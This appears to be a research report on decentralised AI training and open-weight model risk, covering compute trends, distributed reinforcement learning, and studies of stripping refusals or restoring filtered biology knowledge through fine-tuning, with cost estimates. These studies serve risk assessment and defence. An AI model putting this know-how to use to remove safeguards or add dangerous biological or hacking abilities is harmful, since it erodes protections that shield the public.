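Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but is not a finished model. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of its cost. The run was meant to test a different way of dividing the work. Each Covenant participant needed enough memory for the whole model, while Orion split each copy of the model between 16 machines in different places, each with one older A100 chip. It trained at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in a single data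 centre. At 9,000 tokens per second, Orion's 48 chips would have taken almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

This method makes it cheaper to join a training run. Cruz puts the price of renting one of Orion's chips at $1.25 an hour, compared with about $50 for the eight B200s that Covenant required. But based on the speeds and prices the two projects give, a dollar buys roughly the same number of training operations either way.

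Teutonic-I came from a competition. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants took the current best model, trained it further on their own machines and submitted the result, which replaced the old model if it predicted text measurably better. The 2,163 contests held over 70 days produced 203 new winners. The final model beat Covenant-72B on MMLU with less than an eighth of its parameters. Participants' machines never had to synchronise during training, so slow connections hardly mattered. However, the organisers did not record how much compute the participants used or what data they chose, and the participants may have trained on text similar to the test questions. The result is therefore hard to place on a graph of compute against capability.

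### Epoch AI's estimate of the gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year by Epoch AI's estimate, while that used in frontier runs was growing 5 times a year. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years.

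Epoch AI thought that better compression and scheduling could overcome slow connections, even for frontier-sized runs. It saw compute as the harder problem, because a network would have to assemble as many chips as the world's richest companies. Epoch AI considered this unlikely before 2030.

A large company that splits a run between its own data centres faces none of these limits and can start at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers one such run using 10 gigawatts of power, with fast dedicated links between the sites.

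### A moving frontier and a fixed target

Five and a half years is the time to catch a frontier that keeps moving. If a fixed level of capability is dangerous, a distributed run only has to match a model that already exists, which takes much less time. A short calculation gives the difference. Suppose that the largest distributed run now uses D operations, and let:

- G be the compute gap, so that the frontier run uses G × D operations;
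- p be the penalty for training at a distance, meaning how many times more compute a distributed run needs for the same result;
- g be the yearly growth of distributed runs;
- f be the yearly growth of frontier runs;
- a be the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability.

After t years, the distributed run has D × g^t operations, which are worth D × g^t / p in a data centre. The frontier run has grown to G × D × f^t. The two are equal when (g/f)^t = G × p, so the time to catch the moving frontier is:

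t = ln(Gp) / ln(g/f)

Software progress drops out, on the assumption that both sides benefit from it equally. To match today's frontier capability, the distributed run needs only G × D / a^t operations, because better methods keep reducing the requirement. The condition is now (g × a)^t = G × p, and the time is:

t = ln(Gp) / ln(ga)

The table starts from Epoch AI's 1,000-fold gap, with D at 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the frontier run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It uses yearly falls of 1.9-fold, threefold and tenfold for a. The 1.9-fold fall is the low figure that Forethought derived for very small runs, and the other two are near the middle of the published estimates.

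| Goal and assumptions | Years if p = 1 | Years if p = 6 | Size of the distributed run on arrival, if p = 1 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the moving frontier: g = 20, f = 5 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 1.5 × 10^30 |
| Match today's frontier: g = 20, a = 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Match today's frontier: g = 20, a = 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Match today's frontier: g = 5, a = 3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3 × 10^25 |
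| Match today's frontier: g = 5, a = 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Match today's frontier: g = 1, a = 3 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 5 × 10^23 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that every rate stays constant, and nobody knows any of the rates well. Epoch AI's five and a half years would correspond to a gap of about 2,000 in this formula.

Even so, the two goals require very different amounts of compute. In the top row, the distributed run ends up using 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, 3,000 times as much as Grok 4, because the frontier has moved that far in the meantime. Matching a fixed target takes at least 20,000 times less compute and is possible even if distributed runs do not grow. In the last row, the machines that trained a Covenant-sized model could train one at the level of Grok 4 after six years, purely because the methods had improved.

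Multiplying the compute requirement by six, Epoch AI's naive figure for the penalty at 10,000 sites, lengthens each time in the table by only about a quarter, because the growth in compute and efficiency compounds. A group can also avoid most of the penalty by using a few large sites, if it can find people who own them.

The choice of target matters more. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers have largely stopped publishing how much compute they use. If frontier runs have continued to grow fivefold each year, the largest ones in late 2026 used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the gap is now closer to 10,000-fold. The times for p = 1 would then be a third longer, with 1.7 years becoming 2.2. But a leading model does not always need the most compute, as Epoch AI noted of GPT-5. A distributed group trying to match GPT-5 would face a smaller pre-training gap but would also have to reproduce its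 extensive post-training.

### Does the formula fit the past?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 330 times as much as INTELLECT-1 used in late 2024. If there is no penalty, compute for distributed runs grows 20-fold a year, and the compute needed falls threefold a year, the formula gives 1.4 years for a distributed run to match GPT-4, which would be spring 2026. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was roughly level with Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, so the date from these faster assumptions was too early.

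One reason is that distributed runs grew more slowly than Epoch AI's trend. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the largest documented run grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, the formula gives early 2027 as the date when a distributed run would match GPT-4.

Covenant-72B also benefited surprisingly little from software progress. It needed 57% of the compute of Llama 2 70B to reach a similar level more than two and a half years later, so the compute required fell by a factor of only about 1.24 a year. This figure includes any efficiency lost to distributed training. If spreading the run across 20 participants raised the compute required by a factor of 1.8, as Epoch AI's extrapolation implies, the underlying fall was a factor of about 1.5 a year, still less than any value in the table. If training compute grew fivefold a year and the compute required fell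 by the net factor of 1.24, closing a thousandfold gap would take 3.8 years.

This is not a general rate, because Lidin and colleagues wanted to show that an open network could train a large model, and they used a standard design and mostly ordinary web text. Teutonic-I's score suggests that a small model from a decentralised project can do much better with different methods or data, but we can't tell how much more efficient it was without knowing its compute.

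### Can distributed runs keep growing?

If the largest internet run had grown 20-fold in a year, it would have gone from about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2025 to 7 × 10^24 at the end of 2026. One planned run could have come close. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) announced that Covenant's successors on the Bittensor network, which pays people in cryptocurrency for AI work, would train a trillion-parameter model in May. Training it on as much data as Covenant-72B, with every parameter active, would have taken 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

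That summer the successors produced Teutonic-I, which is less than a hundredth of that size. They then prepared a model with 110 billion parameters. According to a copy of its description that greyAll posted in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, the parameters were still random numbers and pre-training had not begun. The model uses only about 7.3 billion parameters for each token, so training it on even 10 trillion tokens would take no more compute than Covenant-72B did. Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest finished run, and growth in 2026 has been much closer to zero than to 20-fold.

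The network also lost the team behind its record. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused one of Bittensor's founders of controlling a network that was supposed to have no one in charge, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Other people continued from the public code, which makes a network hard to shut down, but they did not immediately replace the team's ability to organise a very large run. Open networks also attract sabotage. When Macrocosmos first let anyone join the training of a 15-billion-parameter model, in June 2025, the system collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. The company spent most of the following year on a much smaller test model.

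The world has plenty of AI chips. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used under half of the total. But most of the rest belong to owners who already have uses for them, and a distributed project has to persuade those owners that training its model is a better use.

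Epoch AI looked at two networks to judge how many hardware owners might agree to join a decentralised training run. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked in 2020 at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, 100 days of training would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these two examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow to 50 to 5,000 times their current size.

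It adds that the current rate of growth could last three to six years, but this looks too long. At 20 times a year, a run becomes 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. At that rate, distributed runs would reach the ceilings well before they caught up with the moving frontier. In the table, catching up takes a run 500 times larger than Epoch AI's Bitcoin estimate. Better chips would raise that estimate over five years, though hardly 500-fold. Matching a fixed target takes less compute. If a = 10, the run that matches Grok 4 is only slightly larger than the Folding@home estimate, and all the other runs that match it are far below the Bitcoin estimate.

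Epoch AI probably overstated the starting point too, putting the throughput of Covenant's network at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about a three-hundredth of a leading data centre's. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues published give only about 7 × 10^16. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's estimate that the largest networks would have to grow about 30-fold to reach the scale of Folding@home. A leading data centre therefore had several thousand times the throughput of Covenant's network.

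Folding@home overstates what volunteers could contribute to training. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, notes that 1.4 million of its roughly 2 million devices were ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to training large models. Long, who founded the decentralised training company Pluralis, agrees that volunteers will never be enough and argues for paying participants with a share in the finished model. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* offers Bitcoin, which drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, as an optimistic example of how large a network can grow by paying its participants. That is some 70 times the power drawn by the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024.

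Power is a misleading measure here because Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models and AI chips cost much more per watt. Comparing by price, Epoch AI puts the whole Bitcoin network on a par with a single gigawatt-scale AI site. Bitcoin miners also receive a payment they can sell at once, while a model's owners have to wait and hope it will be worth something. Long accepts that a share in a model is worthless if anyone can copy the model and run it more cheaply elsewhere. He proposes splitting the parameters so that no participant ever has a complete set, but he does not yet describe a working system.

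Covenant-72B's published settings imply 80 days of continuous training, which would have cost 20 participants about $2 million in total at Cruz's price of $50 an hour per participant. The distributed run that matches Grok 4 in 1.7 years is about 160 times larger and would cost around $300 million at the same price, or about $100 million if a = 10. Some companies and governments, or a successful cryptocurrency project, could afford this, but a group of hobbyists could not.

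Growth at the frontier may slow as well. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects lengthening them further to become harder after 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If frontier compute grew threefold a year (f = 3) instead of fivefold, distributed runs growing 20-fold a year would catch up in 3.6 years instead of 5. Distributed runs growing fivefold a year would catch up in 13.5 years, but would never do so if the frontier also grew fivefold. Slower frontier growth would not change the time needed to match a model that already exists.

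### Can distributed groups use the best methods?

The values of a describe what somebody achieved, and a distributed group gets the same benefit only if it can learn how they did it. In September 2026 the AI company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model that has not been post-trained, with about 50 times less compute (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). The comparison measured how well the models predicted private code, new research papers and worked solutions to mathematics problems. Across these three kinds of text and four open-weight models, Magic used 15 to 127 times less compute.

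Magic matched the pre-training of one of 2026's best open-weight models with roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of about $500,000. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used three times as much compute as Magic. So an internet group already had enough compute in early 2026 to do the same, if it had known Magic's methods and could have made them work over the internet. But Magic developed those methods in-house and mainly relies on them to compete with companies that have far more chips, so it has reason to keep them secret. Mertens and colleagues found that some companies use compute dozens of times more efficiently than others, which suggests that such secrets are common.

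Public methods are improving too, though less dramatically. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open project that publishes its designs, data choices and predictions as it works. Marin's mixture-of-experts recipe was 6.7 times more efficient than its earlier recipe in theory, and 3.6 times more efficient in practice on its chips. In August 2026 Marin began a three-month run to train a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. That comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

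Marin is also good evidence that skill and general data are not the main obstacles. The project had ten full-time staff, up from one a year earlier. An earlier run with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of the team's prediction, so other groups can check a plan at small scale before they pay for a large run. Covenant-72B was also trained mainly on a public collection of web text. Data for particular skills, such as hacking, is harder to obtain.

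Some of the best methods are hard to use across distant sites. With a mixture-of-experts model, for example, every site has to store and synchronise all the parameters, not just the active ones. If a run like Marin's used Covenant's approach, each participant would need over seven times as much memory as Covenant's participants had, and would send over seven times as much data per round. Splitting the model between machines, as Orion did, removes the memory problem but requires constant communication during training. Distributed groups may therefore get less than the full value of a even when the methods are public.

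The higher values of a also depend partly on distillation, which a distributed group can do as easily as anyone else because text is easy to send over the internet. Covenant-72B used very little distillation. Its final training phase supplied only about 1% of its data, and about a fifth of that phase was synthetic web text. A later run could use much more. If leading companies found a way to keep their models' outputs from followers, a might fall towards the lower values in the table, and the time to match Grok 4 would rise to about three years even if distributed runs continued to grow fivefold each year.

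No company can withhold a stronger model once its weights are public. A group that has downloaded one can also train it further, which is much cheaper than training a new model from scratch.

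## How much danger can further training add to an open-weight model?

A group that wants to use an open-weight model for harm may train it further either to stop it refusing requests it could already help with, or to teach it a dangerous ability it lacks. Removing refusals takes little compute and is probably possible for every open-weight model. Adding a dangerous ability is harder, and how much further training can add depends mostly on how capable the model already is.

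### Removing refusals

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, from trillions of tokens. Developers then train it to refuse dangerous requests, which takes far less data and mainly changes how the model responds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites the argument that this safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A little more training can remove the wrapper, because the model doesn't have to learn any chemistry or programming to start answering.

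The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026) describes a case in which less than $200 of training on a single graphics card cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1%. At $4 an hour for an H100, $200 buys 50 hours, or about 7 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% of the chip's peak speed. Training Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size, took more than 10,000 times as much computation.

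Closed models have the same weakness if their owners let customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. However, OpenAI can inspect what its customers submit and close their accounts, which no developer can do with a downloaded model. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for weakened safeguards, notes that even harmless fine-tuning can disturb them.

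Refusals are harder to remove from larger models, and a model may lose some of its ability along with them. But according to the Combating Terrorism Center, people have stripped the refusals from large open models within days of their release, and the method has worked on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Most users don't need to do this themselves. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

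Some safeguards are weak to begin with. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent plain, single requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, and about a third of the responses gave real assistance beyond what a web search would return. Two of the models, which had already had their safeguards removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

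An attacker needs a model that is capable as well as compliant. Removing refusals only gives the attacker access to what the model can already do, so it adds more danger when the model is more capable. INTELLECT-1 without refusals would comply with harmful requests but provide very little useful help.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The most thorough public attempt to add dangerous abilities came from OpenAI, which released two open-weight models in August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each token. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make this model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They left out automated AI research because they thought the model was too far from a dangerous level in that area for fine-tuning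 to matter.

They imagined an attacker who has expert staff, good software for RL, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They then played this attacker with OpenAI's own training methods:

1. They used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability.
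2. For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and added expert data on laboratory work and other relevant topics.
3. For hacking, they let it practise on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI calls a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below this level.

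| Test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: four tests run by OpenAI | One point ahead on one, behind on the others | Usually ahead, but on most tests at least one came close |
| Biology: four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking: professional-level puzzles | About 3 points behind | Not compared |
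| Hacking: five simulated networks | Neither completed one unaided | Not compared |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Two Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had come out during the study and were competitive with the tuned model. OpenAI had not fine-tuned them or given them the same web tools, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from them.

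Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, which means much of the gain came from access to knowledge already in the model or on the internet. The tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had built extra training data for that skill.

Training gpt-oss to stop refusing requests could do little to improve its hacking, because it had never refused the hacking tasks. Web search helped it make progress on only 4% of them. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it heavily to work as an agent, and more practice on puzzles did not fix these problems. The other techniques that Wallace and colleagues tried, such as training on another model's successful attempts, added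 no more than four percentage points.

This attack was much larger than one that only removes refusals. Wallace and colleagues do not report what they spent, but the minimum budget they assume for an attacker would buy 250,000 H100-hours at $4 an hour. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a rich and skilled attacker could not have made this particular model far more dangerous by RL alone.

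One reason for caution is that OpenAI wanted to release the model and was judging its own work, though three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) saw the methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that better tools around the model might have helped, and that they did not try more pre-training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a model level with o3 may not have been far below that threshold.

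### Stronger models to start from

The finding applies to a model from August 2025, and attackers can now start from much better ones. Kimi K2 Thinking was available by November 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 and completed a simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, without any malicious training. OpenAI's simulations were different, so the results are not directly comparable. But four of its five were "light" scenarios, and gpt-oss could not finish any of them without help, even after OpenAI had trained it for hacking. A year of ordinary progress in open models seems to have added more hacking ability than OpenAI's deliberate training did.

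A stronger starting point may also make malicious training more productive. RL needs some successes to reward, so a model that completes a simulated network attack one time in ten gains far more from practice than one that never does. GLM-5.3 is consistent with this, having come close to the leading models in hacking after practising cyber tasks. Z.ai may also have made other improvements, so the practice's contribution is unclear, but the case shows that OpenAI's disappointing result with 264 puzzles is not a general limit on what such training can do.

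Wallace and colleagues expected their conclusion to become outdated. They warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level. They also noted that a series of releases could reach that level gradually, with each one looking safe because it was only slightly better than the last.

Each new model therefore needs its own test, and few have had one. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's parameters, the Combating Terrorism Center wrote that nobody outside the company could say how the model would behave with its safeguards removed. A developer that tests only the version it releases learns how often the model refuses, which is the property attackers can change most easily.

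### Can a model resist further training?

Developers have tried to protect open models by training them to forget dangerous material, or to respond badly to attempts to restore it. But Casper and colleagues found that even the best of these defences withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when independent teams attack them. Some of the more resistant defences also damage the model's general knowledge.

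A more promising approach is to keep the material out of pre-training. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, because there is no hidden knowledge to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some of them, a program first searched the training data for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the dangerous topics than those trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

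O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than the best earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier defences, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

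The protection failed when a filtered model was given a passage containing the answer, which it could read and use as well as an unfiltered one. Adding one of the older defences made models worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model the right document could also read it without the model's help. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model might explain the document to someone who could not follow it. Their tests measured factual knowledge through multiple-choice and similar questions, which is quite different from measuring the ability to help make a weapon.

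In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that restoring the knowledge a model lost through data filtering would cost less than $100. They take the training needed to be roughly 300 million tokens, and assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on specialised biological models, which developers usually publish with open weights and often protect by filtering the training data. They trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters and left out proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance,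 at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues also cite work in which the DNA model Evo 2 improved in some potentially dangerous abilities after fine-tuning on virus genomes that its developers had excluded.

Other work from 2026 tries to make dangerous capabilities harder to add through further training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, relearning medicine took 13 times as much fine-tuning data after this filtering as after a standard method for making a finished model forget a subject.

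In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the removed documents at regular intervals during pre-training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To predict medical text as well as an unprotected model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as one protected by filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold for their smallest model, so the method may work better still at larger sizes. But the 1-billion-parameter model still needed only about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, which by the usual formula is 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or half a minute on one H100. After about eight times that much training, it remained worse at medical questions than the filtered model, so restoring all of its medical ability would take longer.

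These experiments use different subjects and define recovery differently, so token counts are not a sound basis for ranking the methods. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a deeper problem with such rankings. A model's parameters can be changed without changing any of its outputs. Changing one of the *Deep Ignorance* models in this way affected how quickly it learned the dangerous material, enough to reverse the order in which two of the models recovered. The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore come from both the missing knowledge and how the parameters happened to be arranged.

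Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. Dangerous biology depends partly on specific facts, which a developer can try to leave out of the training data. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as writing and defending software, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit hacking ability without harming those other skills. Even in biology, a light filter may do very little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction.

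### When would an attacker need more than one site?

The table compares the compute for these kinds of further training with the compute used to train the original model. The figures are estimates based on the token counts, prices and chip speeds already given, so they are accurate only to within about a factor of two.

| Further training | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original training | Approximate cost |
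|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing DETER, 1 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10^16 | 0.01% | Under $1 |
| Relearning filtered biology, 6.9 billion | 1.3 × 10^19 | 0.06% | $50 |
| Relearning viral proteins, 3 billion | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.2 to 0.4% | $47 to $79 |
| Removing refusals, 70 billion | up to 7 × 10^19 | under 0.01% | Under $200 |
| Minimum budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker | 3.6 × 10^23 | 12% | $1 million |

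Only the last row needs more than a single machine for a few days. An attacker who wants a model to stop refusing requests, or to relearn a subject its developer left out, needs neither frontier compute nor distributed training. Splitting such a small job between distant sites would only slow it down.

The models in the middle rows are small, and relearning takes more compute in larger models. Evo 2 was trained with 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If restoring the missing viruses took 0.4% of that, the same share as for the largest protein model, it would require about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 6,000 H100-hours, and cost around $25,000. A hundred chips in one building could finish in under three days. The share might well be larger for Evo 2, since it grew with model size in the experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, but it would have to be many times larger before being confined to one site became a serious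 limit.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than compute for the strongest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In the format OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss, which takes about half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 18 H100s, and training would need more memory. The Combating Terrorism Center calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone who can rent a few large machines can get past it. Splitting the model between distant sites might also work, but renting machines in one place is simpler.

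Distributed training starts to matter at around the scale of the last row. Using 250,000 H100-hours would take more than five months on 64 H100s and ten days on 1,000. Someone with $1 million could rent those 1,000 chips from a cloud company. A group that could not rent them, or did not want one company to see what it was doing, might instead pool machines from many owners. The largest training runs over the internet at the end of 2025 used about the same amount of compute.

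The group would still need data, skill and a good model to start from, and these limited OpenAI's attempt more than compute did. But training at this scale would mostly be RL, which is much easier than pre-training to distribute over slow connections.

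## Can post-training spread across the internet make a weaker model dangerous?

RL works over ordinary internet connections, but the largest run of this kind by the end of 2025 barely improved the model it trained. A run on a better model could achieve more, especially in skills a program can check, such as hacking. The size of the gain depends on what the model can already do some of the time. Users can also get more out of a model without training it, by letting it work longer.

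### Why RL tolerates slow connections

In reinforcement learning, only the machines that update the model need to combine their changes. The others download the model, generate attempts and send back text and scores, without exchanging data with each other.

Generating attempts also takes up most of the machines' time. Generating a token takes only about a third as many operations as training on one, but Epoch AI points out that memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate tokens, so generation uses more chip-hours than training. Developers also discard many attempts because the model can learn nothing from them.

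The remaining problem is delay, because slow downloads would leave many machines idle if contributors had to wait for the newest version of the model before starting work. Asynchronous RL lets them keep working with a slightly outdated copy. This does little harm to training, since a correct solution to a mathematics problem is correct whichever version produced it. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested this in *INTELLECT-2* on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which improved as quickly with a lag of up to four training steps as with none.

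### One cycle of INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 came from Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1. The company started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that its developers had already trained to reason. The training set had 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. Anyone could contribute a machine without permission, and Epoch AI counts over 800 of them, though the acknowledgements name only 18 contributors. Each round of training worked like this:

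1. A trusted cluster publishes the latest version of the model. Relay servers pass it on to contributors, who took 14 minutes on average to download its 62 gigabytes.
2. A fixed formula assigns problems to each contributor, so nobody can pick the easy ones. The contributor's machine writes 16 answers to each problem.
3. A program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with a deduction for missing a requested length.
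4. Contributors upload their answers with a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Other machines check a sample of these, which is up to 100 times faster than generating the answers, and the network expels anyone who cheated.
5. The cluster compares the answers to each problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average mark is 0.25, so a right answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25, ignoring length. If all 16 have the same mark, there is nothing to learn and the cluster discards them.
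6. Once it has 4,096 useful answers, the cluster updates the model eight times, making the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. It then publishes the new version.

In the main run, contributors took 43 minutes to download the model and generate enough checked answers, with about 29 of those minutes coming after the download. Updating the model took the cluster another 21 minutes. The cluster would have been idle two thirds of the time if these steps had run one after another, so contributors worked on later rounds while it was updating. Because 43 minutes is about as long as two updates, the cluster learned from answers written by a model two versions old.

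Most of the data goes to the contributors. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the longest length requested, the useful ones from a whole round would total less than 0.2 gigabytes of text. Downloading the model would take 83 minutes on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. This is a delay of about four rounds, the longest lag that Jaghouar and colleagues tested.

Much larger models would be harder to train this way. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, and sending out each new version at INTELLECT-2's average speed would take over five hours. Kimi K3 would also be too big for most contributors' machines. Several machines can share one copy, as Prime Intellect has done in a project that generated training data over the internet, but they then have to communicate more.

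In INTELLECT-2, the contributors' machines did 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster. But the run was only partly decentralised, because every update took place on that cluster and a central program assigned the work. Stopping either would have stopped the run. Both might be hard to find, however, because the cluster can be small. With answers of 10,000 tokens, about 16 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could finish the updates in 21 minutes.

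### Did INTELLECT-2 improve on its base?

Jaghouar and colleagues compared the finished model with the one they started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

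The largest gain, 2.2 points on AIME 2024, is worth less than one question because the test has only 30. Even that gain may not be real. Kryś and colleagues write that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than its base model, citing *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a re-examination of reasoning models. They add that it is unclear whether decentralised training is responsible or whether RL research has a wider problem.

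There is good evidence of a wider problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a model's score on small mathematics tests could vary by 5 to 15 points depending on the random sampling of its answers. Running the same test on different hardware changed scores by up to 8%. When they retested several RL-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model under the same conditions, most were no better than the original, including some whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%.

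QwQ-32B was also difficult to improve because it had already been through extensive RL. Jaghouar and colleagues found it less stable to train than another model built on the same pre-trained base. They think a better starting model, or better data and practice tasks, would produce larger gains.

The run was also fairly small. All of Prime Intellect's experiments with this setup took two weeks. If the machines ran without a break and answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the experiments used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in total, including generation. Pre-training Covenant-72B over the internet took about 12 times as much compute. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that hundreds of machines can take part in RL over the internet, but weak evidence about how much a larger run could improve a better model.

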